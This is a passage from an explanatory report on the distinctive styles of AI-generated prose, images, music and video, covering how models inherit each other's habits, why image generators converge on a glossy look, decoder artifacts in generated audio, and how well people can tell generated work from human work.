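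The errors in Desai and colleagues' experiment fit this mechanism. The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude. But Fable 5.2 recognised Moonshot's two previous releases 93% and 77% of the time. Most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models were misattributed to GPT. Elon Musk has testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, and a US government advisory says that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

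A model that doesn't recognise a new model's writing may also guess a famous name. Desai and colleagues checked for this by looking at the reasons the models gave. Most explanations for attributing an open model's text to Claude mentioned few of Claude's particular traits, which suggests guessing. The texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three of the strongest models noted the same dry wit in them as in Claude's, and had found Claude's traits far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. A stylometric analysis that did not rely on these explanations found the same shifts.

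The best explanation for the style of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is therefore that they inherited it from Claude. They could have picked up Claude's habits from generated text on the web, so the resemblance doesn't prove that anyone distilled Claude deliberately. Sun and colleagues found that models can inherit many such habits from synthetic training data, whatever its source.

Text from a distilled model can still be told apart from its teacher's. Modarres and colleagues trained programs to distinguish three students from their teachers, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The programs were right 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. The difference in the Mistral pair may be crude, because features such as length and layout were enough to separate the two models 99% of the time. These programs had been trained on examples from both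 models, whereas the models in Desai and colleagues' test had to rely on their existing training. A student's text can therefore pass for its teacher's when the observer has seen no examples from the student, even if a program trained on both can separate them.

### Similar ideas in different words

Models look almost interchangeable when their answers are compared using embeddings, yet programs can usually identify which model wrote a text. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, explain the conflict by separating an answer's meaning from its form. They had people rate how alike 90 pairs of answers were in each respect. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with the ratings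 for form, which people judged largely by lists, headings and length. The Hivemind figures are therefore weak evidence about style in particular.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 requests from Infinity-Chat, using 25 measures. For each measure they calculated the average distance between two answers by the same model (D_same), between answers to the same request by different models (D_different), and between answers drawn at random from all requests and models (D_random). They combined the three into a score:

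(D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

A score of 1 means that outputs from different models are as close to each other as outputs from the same model. A score of 0 means that they are no closer than random pairs.

| What is compared | Same model | Different models | Random pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
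| Parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.72 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

The models mostly said similar things, with a similar mix of parts of speech. They differed much more in wording, headings, and how they began and ended an answer. The lowest scores exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A random pair of answers nearly always comes from two different models, so if a model ends every answer the same way whatever the request, the score will be close to 0 even when the models differ only slightly. Measured by distance, which is a safer guide, closings differ about three times as much between models as within one.

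Models can therefore all write unlike humans and still differ from one another. Russell and colleagues found this in stories, and Gupta and Ishihara found something similar in product reviews. On their map of writing style, each of the six models formed its own cluster even when imitating real people, and four of the clusters were clearly further from the human reviews than the other two. Druck's counts also fit this pattern, since about a third of the habits were shared between model families and the rest were not. Readers can use the shared habits to recognise machine writing, but they need the others to tell Claude from Gemini.

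Preference tuning may help make models more alike in meaning but less alike in presentation. Qiu and colleagues compared two series of open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. The distance in meaning between the two series fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after direct preference optimisation (DPO). By the end of training, however, they differed more in their headings, openings and closings than they had after supervised fine-tuning. The study compared only two series, so these results may not hold for other models.

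Over time, models have become more alike in some ways and less alike in others. Qiu and colleagues compared one release per year from each of five families of open models, from 2024 to 2026. Between families, the distance in overall meaning fell by 10% and differences in the use of lists fell by 40%, but differences in vocabulary range rose by 78% and differences in closings rose by 169%. The families moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly between them. Each model also repeated itself more, with its outputs becoming more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models. These counts give only a rough picture because the measures overlap and the models' sizes varied from year to year. The study also left out the largest commercial models.

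Parikh's census does include the large commercial models, though only for one-word answers. Successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen generally matched other models' answers more often. Claude followed the same trend until Opus 4.5, which had the highest match rate of all 105 models, but some later versions matched less often. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers were about half as likely as Opus 4.5's to match those of other models.

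## Do generated images, music and video have a style of their own?

Researchers can count words to measure which habits language models share and which differ, but pictures and recordings need other measures. They can carry two kinds of mark that are easy to confuse. One is a style that people can learn to see or hear, such as glossy light, smooth skin or a stock arrangement. The other is a low-level trace, a faint regularity in the pixels or sound wave that only software can detect. The style comes mainly from the training data and tuning, while the trace comes mainly from the generator's design, so a developer could remove one and leave the other.

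### How pictures acquire the "AI look"

Many users describe an "AI look" of shiny surfaces, bright light, waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) finds it in pictures from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) adds bland compositions and oversaturated colours. These descriptions come from people who use generators a lot, not from counts of how often the features appear.

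Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over about 50 steps, with the prompt steering each step.

The narrowing can begin before training, when developers choose the pictures. Many developers use a program that scores pictures for beauty, and keep the ones with high scores. The image company Krea found that one popular scorer, LAION Aesthetics, strongly favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright light. Suppose 20% of the available pictures have blurred backgrounds, and a filter keeps half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Blurred backgrounds then make up 56% of the training set, and a model that matches those proportions will blur the background in more than half of its pictures.

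Guidance narrows the results further when someone uses the finished model. At each step, the software makes two predictions of the picture, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = without prompt + *w* × (with prompt − without prompt)

A *w* of 1 leaves the model's prediction unchanged. Higher values push the picture towards the features that distinguish pictures that fit the prompt from pictures in general. In the ideal case, guidance multiplies each picture's probability by P(prompt | picture) raised to the power *w* − 1, so it favours pictures that almost anyone would describe with the prompt's words.

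For the prompt "a lighthouse", 60% of the model's unguided pictures might show a tower on rocks and 40% the view from inside the lamp room. If the prompt fits the first kind with a probability of 0.9 and the second with 0.6, a guidance scale *w* of 7.5, a common default, multiplies the odds of the tower by (0.9/0.6)^6.5, or about 14. This raises the tower's share from 60% to 95%. Real sampling follows this calculation only roughly, but it also shifts toward the tower, and the lamp-room view nearly disappears although the model can draw it.

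Switching guidance off may not bring the variety back. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) says that Krea ran its last stage of reinforcement learning without guidance. The model's unguided pictures soon became much closer to its guided ones, so later training can build some of the effect of guidance into the model itself.

### Tuning on people's choices

Image developers also tune their models with reward models, much as chatbot developers do. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects variety. They started from FLUX.1 Dev, an open image model, and tuned it with HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. HPS-v2.1 converts the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers and scores how well they match.

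This reward model scores smooth, glossy pictures too highly. In one example, a generator prompted for minimalism produced an oily, over-rendered picture, which the reward model scored high and a human judge scored low. Tuning amplifies small differences in reward, so a generator trained on such scores can end up making nearly everything glossy. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse.

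To measure variety, the researchers wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds: faces, style, layout and tone. The face prompts specified age, ethnicity, sex and a feature such as arched eyebrows, and the researchers calculated the average similarity between all pairs of faces. For style, they asked for subjects such as a fire hydrant in the Rococo style and estimated how much of the range of real paintings the pictures covered. For layout, they compared the positions of objects in pictures from the same prompt. For tone, they added up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

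The table compares the starting model with versions tuned by three existing methods and by D²-Align, the researchers' own method. Lower is better for facial similarity, and higher is better for the other three measures of variety.

| Version | Tuning steps | Reward score | Likeness of faces | Range of styles | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
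| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 20 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised the reward most also lost variety on every measure. Flow-GRPO kept only a quarter of the starting model's range of styles. Both methods produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. They also failed to produce black and white images or dark, low-key lighting when prompted to. This is worse than a narrow default, because a user who asks for something different doesn't get it.

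D²-Align adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt in the reward model. The researchers first looked for a fixed shift in these numbers that would make the starting model's own pictures score well, then tuned the generator on scores computed with that shift. Twenty people compared pictures from all five versions for 100 prompts and picked D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time, against the 20% expected by chance. The gloss therefore seems to come less from people's preferences than from a reward model's inaccurate estimates of them.

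This evidence is limited because the researchers tested their own method on their own benchmark, with one starting model. The two methods that collapsed ran for 300 steps, while the other two ran for 20. A step isn't the same amount of training in every method, but the length of the tuning may still explain part of the difference. The choice of reward also matters, since adding a second score for how well the picture matched the prompt tripled Flow-GRPO's range of styles to 0.133. The starting model covered only about 18% of the range of real paintings, so much of the narrowness was there before this tuning.

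### Krea's attempts to avoid the look

In late July 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, released a model meant to escape the look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents it as an "opinionated" model that overcomes oversaturation. According to Krea's account, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, the look arose partly because developers prioritised correct hands, legible text and obedience to odd requests, and generated images lost some of the messier, more varied style of early generators.

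Krea also objects to averaging people's tastes. More raters help when a picture can be right or wrong, as with anatomy or spelling. But if one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawing, a model tuned on both sets of choices satisfies neither. Krea instead tuned its model towards a particular taste.

The blogger tried the result on three photographs. Claude described each one, and OpenAI's image generator and Krea's model each made a picture from the description. OpenAI's picture of a tortoiseshell cat followed the description more exactly, but the blogger preferred Krea's. OpenAI's portrait of the blogger had shiny skin and a heavily blurred background, and Krea's had neither. However, the description had asked for "a soft bokeh effect", meaning a blurred background, so the blur isn't evidence of OpenAI's default. Three comparisons judged by one person show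 little more than that a different look is possible.

A model built to favour a particular aesthetic still has a style of its own. Its pictures may not look like Midjourney's, but if enough people use it, viewers can learn to recognise its style too. Krea (2026) instead designed Krea 2, its first model built from scratch, to cover many styles. The company complains that other models default to something "polished, safe, and nice".

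Lee and colleagues used beauty scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, to keep Krea 2 broad. Ordinary quality filters can throw out pictures with motion blur that the photographer intended. The team also removed AI-generated pictures from the pretraining data, because even a small proportion of them biased the results. They argue that models readily pick up the look of generated pictures because these are easier to learn than real ones. If that is right, the AI look could pass from one company's model to another's through pictures on the web, much as verbal habits can.

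Preference tuning also often made even the preferred pictures less likely, along with the rejected ones but at a different rate, and the model drifted away from its pretraining. This drift appeared as fine-grained artifacts, so tuning can leave low-level flaws as well as a visible style.

The look can even come from a language model. Users tend to write short prompts, so Krea trained a language model to expand them into detailed descriptions. When the reward depended mainly on picture quality, the expander tended to settle on one safe style. Lee and colleagues added a reward for pictures that differed from each other, but when they reduced its weight too far during training, the variety quickly collapsed again. Krea has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells its models partly on their variety, but theory predicts the same problem, and Krea encountered it in its own product.

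### How much of a caption survives in the picture?

If language models write more of the prompts, their verbal habits might carry over into pictures. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 images, most of them from standard research collections of photographs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each described every image three times, in increasing detail. A program trained on these captions correctly identified which model had written a new caption 99.7% of the time.

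The researchers then gave the captions to image generators and trained another program to identify, from the picture alone, which model had written the caption. With the best generator, FLUX.1-schnell, the program was right 49.85% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The same kind of program scored 76.7% at telling three collections of real images apart, so it wasn't simply too weak for the task. People who had first studied 50 labelled examples were right about 42% of the time on pictures and about 78% on captions, where the program did far better.

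The captions differed in content as well as wording. Gemini's were usually the most detailed and mentioned basic colours 5.2 times on average, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o. Claude's more often described the foreground, the background and the lines that lead the eye. After another model paraphrased the captions, the program still identified the source more than 95% of the time.

Most of this information reached the generator. Tao and colleagues could still identify the captioning model 94% and 99.7% of the time after two common text encoders had converted the captions into numbers. So the loss must happen while the generator draws the picture. In one case, a caption specified a high angle, but the picture showed the scene at eye level. Captions with different words for the colour of an acorn produced acorns that looked much the same.

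These tests identify the model that wrote the caption, not the one that generated the picture, so they don't show whether each generator has its own recognisable look. The results fit the idea that generators produce standard scenes when a prompt asks for something subtler, but a generator that simply failed to follow long prompts would give similar results. The generators in the study were also already a year or more old. If newer ones follow instructions better, their pictures should preserve more of the differences between captions, and Tao and colleagues suggest using the test to measure this.

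### From the Prime Minister to a red room

Small defaults add up when models work on each other's output. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes an experiment in which Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt and LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt, and each loop ran for 100 rounds. The experiment used 100 deliberately varied starting prompts, each at seven temperature settings for LLaVA, for a total of 700 loops.

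One loop began with a Prime Minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. The first pictures showed what might be a politician with a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, then a more luxurious library, and finally a grand red room. Other loops ended with stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or a lone tree. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music" and sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups.

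Higher temperatures made each step more variable but didn't prevent the drift. The drift also appeared when the researchers combined four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%. The loss of detail may therefore be due as much to the 50-word descriptions as to the pictures.

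The evidence for 12 motifs is weaker than the evidence for the drift. When applied to one temperature at a time, the same method found roughly 15 to 20 groups, even though part of the collection can't contain more motifs than the whole. Some of the groups are also broad, such as domestic scenes and food. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, loops that ran for up to 1,000 rounds sometimes jumped to another stock motif after several hundred.

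Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training data, which reflect what people like to photograph. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people also simplify stories and drawings when they pass them along a chain, so drift towards the familiar isn't unique to machines. Hintze's study did not include a human chain for comparison.

A loop also exaggerates what a user would see in one picture. Suppose that in each round a picture has a 5% chance of turning into a stock scene, and a stock scene has a 1% chance of turning into something else. After one round, 5% of the pictures are stock scenes, which hardly anyone would notice, but after 100 rounds 83% are. The experiment is good evidence of which way the models are biased, but it doesn't show much about how strong the biases are in ordinary use.

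### Traces in sound

Listeners are unlikely to hear the best-understood marks in generated music. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at the streaming service Deezer explained these marks in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). Deezer has a practical reason to study them, since AI music made up more than half of new uploads by July 2026, according to a company announcement cited in *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026).

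Music generators usually first produce a compressed form of the music, with far fewer values per second than a recording. A decoder then expands this into sound, often through several layers called deconvolutions. A layer with a stride of *k* turns each value into *k* values. In effect, it inserts *k* − 1 zeros after each one and smooths the result with a filter learned in training.

If a layer with a stride of 8 receives 1,000 values per second and every value is 5, the padded signal is a 5 followed by seven zeros, repeated 1,000 times a second. It therefore contains tones at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. The filter should remove them but usually leaves a faint remainder. Real signals aren't constant, but their average inside the decoder is often not zero, which is enough to produce the tones.

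*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) states that a layer with stride *k* generally produces ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks in the spectrum, spaced at intervals equal to the layer's input rate. The example has five peaks, including one at zero. When a decoder stacks several layers, their peaks combine into a pattern that repeats at different scales.

In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Afchar and colleagues proved that the positions of the peaks in the frequency spectrum depend only on the design of the decoder, so retraining a generator on different music would not move them. They found the predicted peaks in several open models and similar ones in the commercial generators Suno and Udio. According to a conference review of the paper, a simple detector based on the peaks was right more than 99% of the time on generators with the layers that produce them.

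Evenly spaced peaks form a repeating pattern, so a second frequency analysis of the spectrum makes them clearer. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) used this method on ten-second clips from a generator called JASCO. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) found comparable marks in synthetic speech, with narrow peaks near 6 and 10 kHz in the average spectrum of 200 recordings from the speech generator CosyVoice2. It also explains how decoders that build sound from frequencies, instead of predicting the wave directly, can leave their own peaks.

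Researchers first noticed this kind of flaw in pictures. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel gets contributions from two inputs and the pixels in between get only one. In two dimensions, this produces a faint checkerboard.

These traces come from the decoder rather than the composition, so they can outlast changes in musical fashion, but a new decoder design can immediately move or remove them. Two generators that share a decoder may leave much the same peaks, even if one makes only techno and the other only hymns.

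### Does generated music sound alike, and what about video?

Spectral peaks are not evidence that generated songs resemble one another in melody, harmony or arrangement. *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) tries to detect generated songs from features of the music itself, which can work only if they differ from human songs in ways a musician might describe. Even a working detector wouldn't prove that generated songs sound alike, since they can differ from human music in many separate ways. To find a shared musical style, researchers would have to give several generators and several songwriters the same briefs and compare the songs.

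The evidence on images is better, but still thinner than the evidence on prose, where researchers have compared how often models and people use particular words and clauses. Chen and colleagues measured variety and Hintze and colleagues measured drift, but neither counted how often photographers blur a background or light a face from the front. Without such rates, the AI look remains a description that many people recognise, with plausible causes.

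Video generators share many of these causes. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that tuned video models on rewards. A decoder that expands compressed frames can also leave regular patterns in them, as it does in single pictures. A glossy default and low-level traces are therefore likely in video too, though this is inferred from how the systems work, not measured in the generators of 2026. Measures made for still pictures would also miss habits specific to video. For example, a generator could vary its faces, colours and settings from clip to clip but still be recognisable because the camera always moves slowly forward.

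## Can people tell generated work from human work?

A program can detect generated work from noun counts and spectral peaks, but a reader or listener may never notice them. Researchers test people by showing them a mixture of human and generated work and counting how often they identify the source correctly. If half of the material is generated, guessing is right 50% of the time. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 such studies from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracies from 28% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in the judges and in what they judged.

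### Readers who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge whether people or models had written each of 300 non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. Models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, to about the same length. The articles came in five batches of 60, and in two batches the researchers tried to disguise the generated articles.

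Nine people judged the first batch of articles, some written by humans and the rest by GPT-4o. Four of them either did not use chatbots or did not use them for writing. They flagged 57% of the generated articles as generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than chance, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five often used chatbots for work such as editing and copywriting. They caught 93% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

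Only these five judged the other batches, which included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model. Their majority verdict was wrong on one article out of 300, though their individual results varied a good deal. The last column of the table covers only the o1-pro articles that the researchers had not disguised.

| Reader | Generated articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | o1-pro articles caught |
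|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7% | 97% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 90% |
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 17% |
| 4 | 97% | 6% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 1% | 93% |
| Majority | 99% | 0% | 97% |

Reader 3 did well on GPT-4o and Claude but missed most of the articles by o1-pro, which often used contractions and slang that Reader 3 took as signs of a human author. Reader 2, who had never used Claude and looked mainly for words that chatbots overuse, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as generated. Three other readers who had never used Claude still caught at least 97% of its articles.

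A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters when they are usually right and make different mistakes. If five readers each catch 90% of generated articles and wrongly flag 5% of human ones, and their errors are independent, the majority catches about 99% and wrongly flags about 0.1%. Voting would hardly help the inexperienced readers, because five people who are each right 52% of the time would reach a correct majority only about 54% of the time. The record of no false positives comes from only 150 human articles, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 2%.

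The five readers' explanations show that they made different mistakes because they looked for different things. Reader 1 noticed names, and about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude did mention an Emily or a Sarah. Reader 4 paid attention to how an article flowed, and Reader 5 to whether the quotations sounded natural. Vocabulary came up most often, in 53% of all the explanations, while sentence structure came up in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. When they judged the o1-pro batch, the readers often pointed out that human authors repeat "says", while models use alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

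The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced readers looked for particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse is true. Vocabulary sometimes misled the experienced readers too. They mentioned it in 31% of their explanations for mistaking a human article for AI, typically because its author had used a word like "delve".

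Russell and colleagues gave the readers no training or feedback, so the experienced ones must already have had the skill, probably from using chatbots. After one frequent user did almost perfectly in a pilot, the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well on the same batch. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to use chatbots, and people who edit for a living may read more closely anyway.

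### Specialists in nine languages

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 people who research or work with language models tried to tell human text from generated text, each in their native language. Their average accuracy was 87.6% across 8,778 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages.

Accuracy varied widely with the material. It was 99.8% on peer reviews in English and 99.6% on GPT-4o's answers to questions from a Chinese website, but 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that tweets are too short to contain many clues, and that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data includes so much of it. In the other material, human texts had more exact names, dates and figures, more cultural detail, and more variation in length and structure.

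In most of the tests, the specialists saw a human and a generated text side by side and had to pick the human one, which is easier than judging a single text. The standard statistical model of such choices assumes that each text gives an impression of its source, with some random error. Under this model, someone who classifies 80% of single texts correctly would choose correctly from 88% of pairs. Only two of the tests used single texts, one with the Arabic tweets and the other with Russian academic summaries, where accuracy was 80%. Most of the tests also had only one judge, so a low score may reflect the judge as much as the material.

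### Readers without special practice

*Bot or not*, a Villanova University study published in Judgment and Decision Making in August 2026, found much lower accuracy. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 905 adults each read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and guessed which one the person wrote. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in another. An agency report in The Star, *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), gave only the 40% figure.

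If the two experiments were of similar size, 40% is too far below 50% to be chance. The readers in that experiment noticed a difference between the stories but misjudged which ones a person had written. Deena Weisberg, a psychologist on the team, told reporters that people assume creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience. Readers who assume this would naturally attribute the more moving story to a person, even if AI wrote it.

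Readers who knew more about fiction did no better in these experiments, but those who reported more expertise with AI did better. This agrees with Russell and colleagues, although each person in these experiments judged only one pair of stories, too few to show who can reliably tell them apart. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes an informal poll in which the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words, half of them generated. The 964 voters could not reliably tell which were which.

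People were already failing to tell generated text from human writing by 2023. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes research by Maurice Jakesch, Jeff Hancock and colleagues in which people judged profiles from dating, freelancing and holiday-rental websites and were right 50% to 52% of the time. They tended to agree with one another, and they were misled by taking informal language, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people and found that they could not reliably tell human articles from those of six models.

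To interpret how often a model passes as human, we need to know how often real people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took GPT-4o for a person 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. If they also recognised real people 77% of the time, they could not tell the two apart, but if they recognised real people 95% of the time, they could to some extent.

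The general public does better in some tests. In one by Szabó and colleagues, included in Ramos's review, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the source of narrative texts 66% of the time. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people whether a person or a model had written short justifications of moral and other choices. Accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

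Each participant in Lancaster University's unusually large public online quiz on text judges 15 positive hotel reviews (*Text editions*, 2026). The prompts for the generated reviews ranged from a one-line request to instructions to include details and typing errors. By 20 July 2026, people had completed the quiz 7,066 times with an average accuracy of 64.8%, up from 60.7% across 589 completed quizzes in February. Most of the later participants came after a Guardian article about AI and language, and the later participants' average works out at about 65%. The rise therefore probably reflects a different group of people rather than a general improvement.

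The scores also suggest that some people are better at this than others. If everyone had the same 64.8% chance of judging each review correctly, luck would give the scores out of 15 a variance of about 3.4, but the actual variance was 5.0. A standard deviation of about nine percentage points in people's underlying accuracy would explain the extra 1.6. Someone one standard deviation above the average would then get about 74% right, still well below Russell and colleagues' experienced readers.

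### Why the results differ

Ramos concludes that people in general don't distinguish generated from human work reliably better than chance. Only 8 of the 34 results in the review were statistically above 50%. But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many works each one judged. In a study by Goodman and colleagues, two people judged personal statements from applicants to a physical therapy programme and were right 97% and 99% of the time. With two judges, even a perfect score has a margin of error from about 34% to 100%, so this result doesn't count as above chance. Nor does the result for two expert poets who both recognised a generated poem. The count therefore understates what some people can do, though it is a fair summary of the larger studies.

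Practice explains more of the variation in the text results than anything else. Russell and colleagues' two groups read the same 60 articles, so genre, length and model can't explain why their results differed. Professional knowledge of the subject seems to matter less. In studies that Ramos reviews, 20 experienced surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts in their own field only 54% of the time, and 17 medical school admissions committee members were right about 56% of personal statements.

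Those admissions readers judged the same kind of text as the two readers in Goodman and colleagues' study, who were almost always right. Genre alone therefore doesn't determine how hard generated text is to recognise. The research teams may have prompted their models differently, or the two successful readers may have known what to look for.

Length probably matters too, since a longer text contains more evidence. Wang and colleagues' specialists did worst on tweets, and Russell and colleagues' readers read whole articles. But tweets also differ from articles in style and subject, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of length. A controlled test would give the same readers 50, 200 and 800 words of the same articles.

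Researchers can also make a test harder by choosing the most convincing examples. If 30% of a generator's outputs would pass as human, someone who makes four and keeps the best has a 76% chance of having one that passes. Temple University researchers deliberately did not refine or select their generated texts, and their 194 participants were still right only 57% of the time, so people without practice can be fooled even without selection. Suspicion can also improve accuracy. In a small study by Kober and colleagues, also in Ramos's review, people identified their conversation partner correctly 85% of the time when the researchers had warned them that it might be a chatbot, and 52% without the warning.

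### Pictures and faces

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to distinguish photographs of men and women from pictures that Midjourney v7 had made from the photographs' captions. They judged the pictures in sets of 20 and were right 54% of the time. Pavão had run each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, because many of the others still looked artificial. The 54% therefore applies to the hardest cases, although people who post fake photographs presumably select them in the same way. In a 2025 image quiz by Roca and colleagues, which Pavão cites, accuracy was also only slightly above guessing.

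Participants in Pavão's test were right about the easiest picture 87% of the time and about the hardest picture 26% of the time. They took about seven seconds per picture on average, and slower answers were more often correct. People who scroll past a picture in a second would probably do worse.

Whether people recognise a generated picture depends at least as much on the generator as on the viewer. Högemann and colleagues, in a study that Ramos reviews, showed 104 adults photorealistic pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The participants recognised 63.7% of the generated pictures overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. Viewers can't use waxy skin, a familiar part of the "AI look", as a clue in pictures without people.

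Experience seems to help less with pictures than with text. Högemann and colleagues found that using AI tools, working in media or editing images had no significant effect on how well people did, although older participants did somewhat worse. But someone who uses AI tools may use only chatbots, so this doesn't directly test people who make pictures every day. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) summarises earlier work on art, in which people recognised generated pieces with moderate accuracy.

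Generated faces are particularly convincing. In Ramos's review, the 166 participants studied by Sarno and colleagues scored below chance on faces, and the 250 studied by Chow and colleagues were right 61% of the time. Chow and colleagues found that some people were consistently better than others. Scores in Pavão's test, which did not focus on faces, also varied more than chance would explain.

### Voices, music and video

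In all three voice studies in Ramos's review, listeners distinguished synthetic voices from human ones with above-chance accuracy. In one of them, by Yoon and colleagues, 36 Korean speakers correctly identified 75.4% of the recordings. Ramos suggests that small flaws in timing, pitch or rhythm may make synthetic voices easier to recognise than generated text or images.

That doesn't make people safe from impersonation. In another of the three studies, Barrington and colleagues tested 294 listeners and still concluded that people are poorly equipped to recognise voice clones. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which people took clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Participants in that study judged whose voice they heard, not whether it was synthetic. A listener could notice something slightly artificial in a recording and still believe that it came from a relative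 on a bad phone line.

The average score on Lancaster University's speech quiz was 69.8% across 1,681 completed quizzes, each with 15 clips of three to five seconds. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) explains that the clips come from a 2019 research collection and include some voices chosen for being obviously synthetic. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well people can detect current voice clones.

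People scored lower on singing. Lancaster University's *Music editions* describes a nine-sample quiz in which participants are told to judge the voice and ignore the instruments. The average score over 883 completed quizzes was 54.6%. Real singers' recordings often include pitch correction and other effects, which can make a human voice sound synthetic. Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) warns against using the three quizzes to rank the media by difficulty, because their samples and participants differ.

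*Human or AI* (Thanh, 2026) reports a Deezer survey in which 97% of listeners could not tell generated music from human songs. This is a share of listeners, so it doesn't mean that 97% of their judgements were wrong. If a test requires people to label every song correctly, 87.5% of those who guess would fail with three songs, and 97% would fail with five. The figure can't be compared with accuracies from other tests unless we know the number of songs and the rule for passing.

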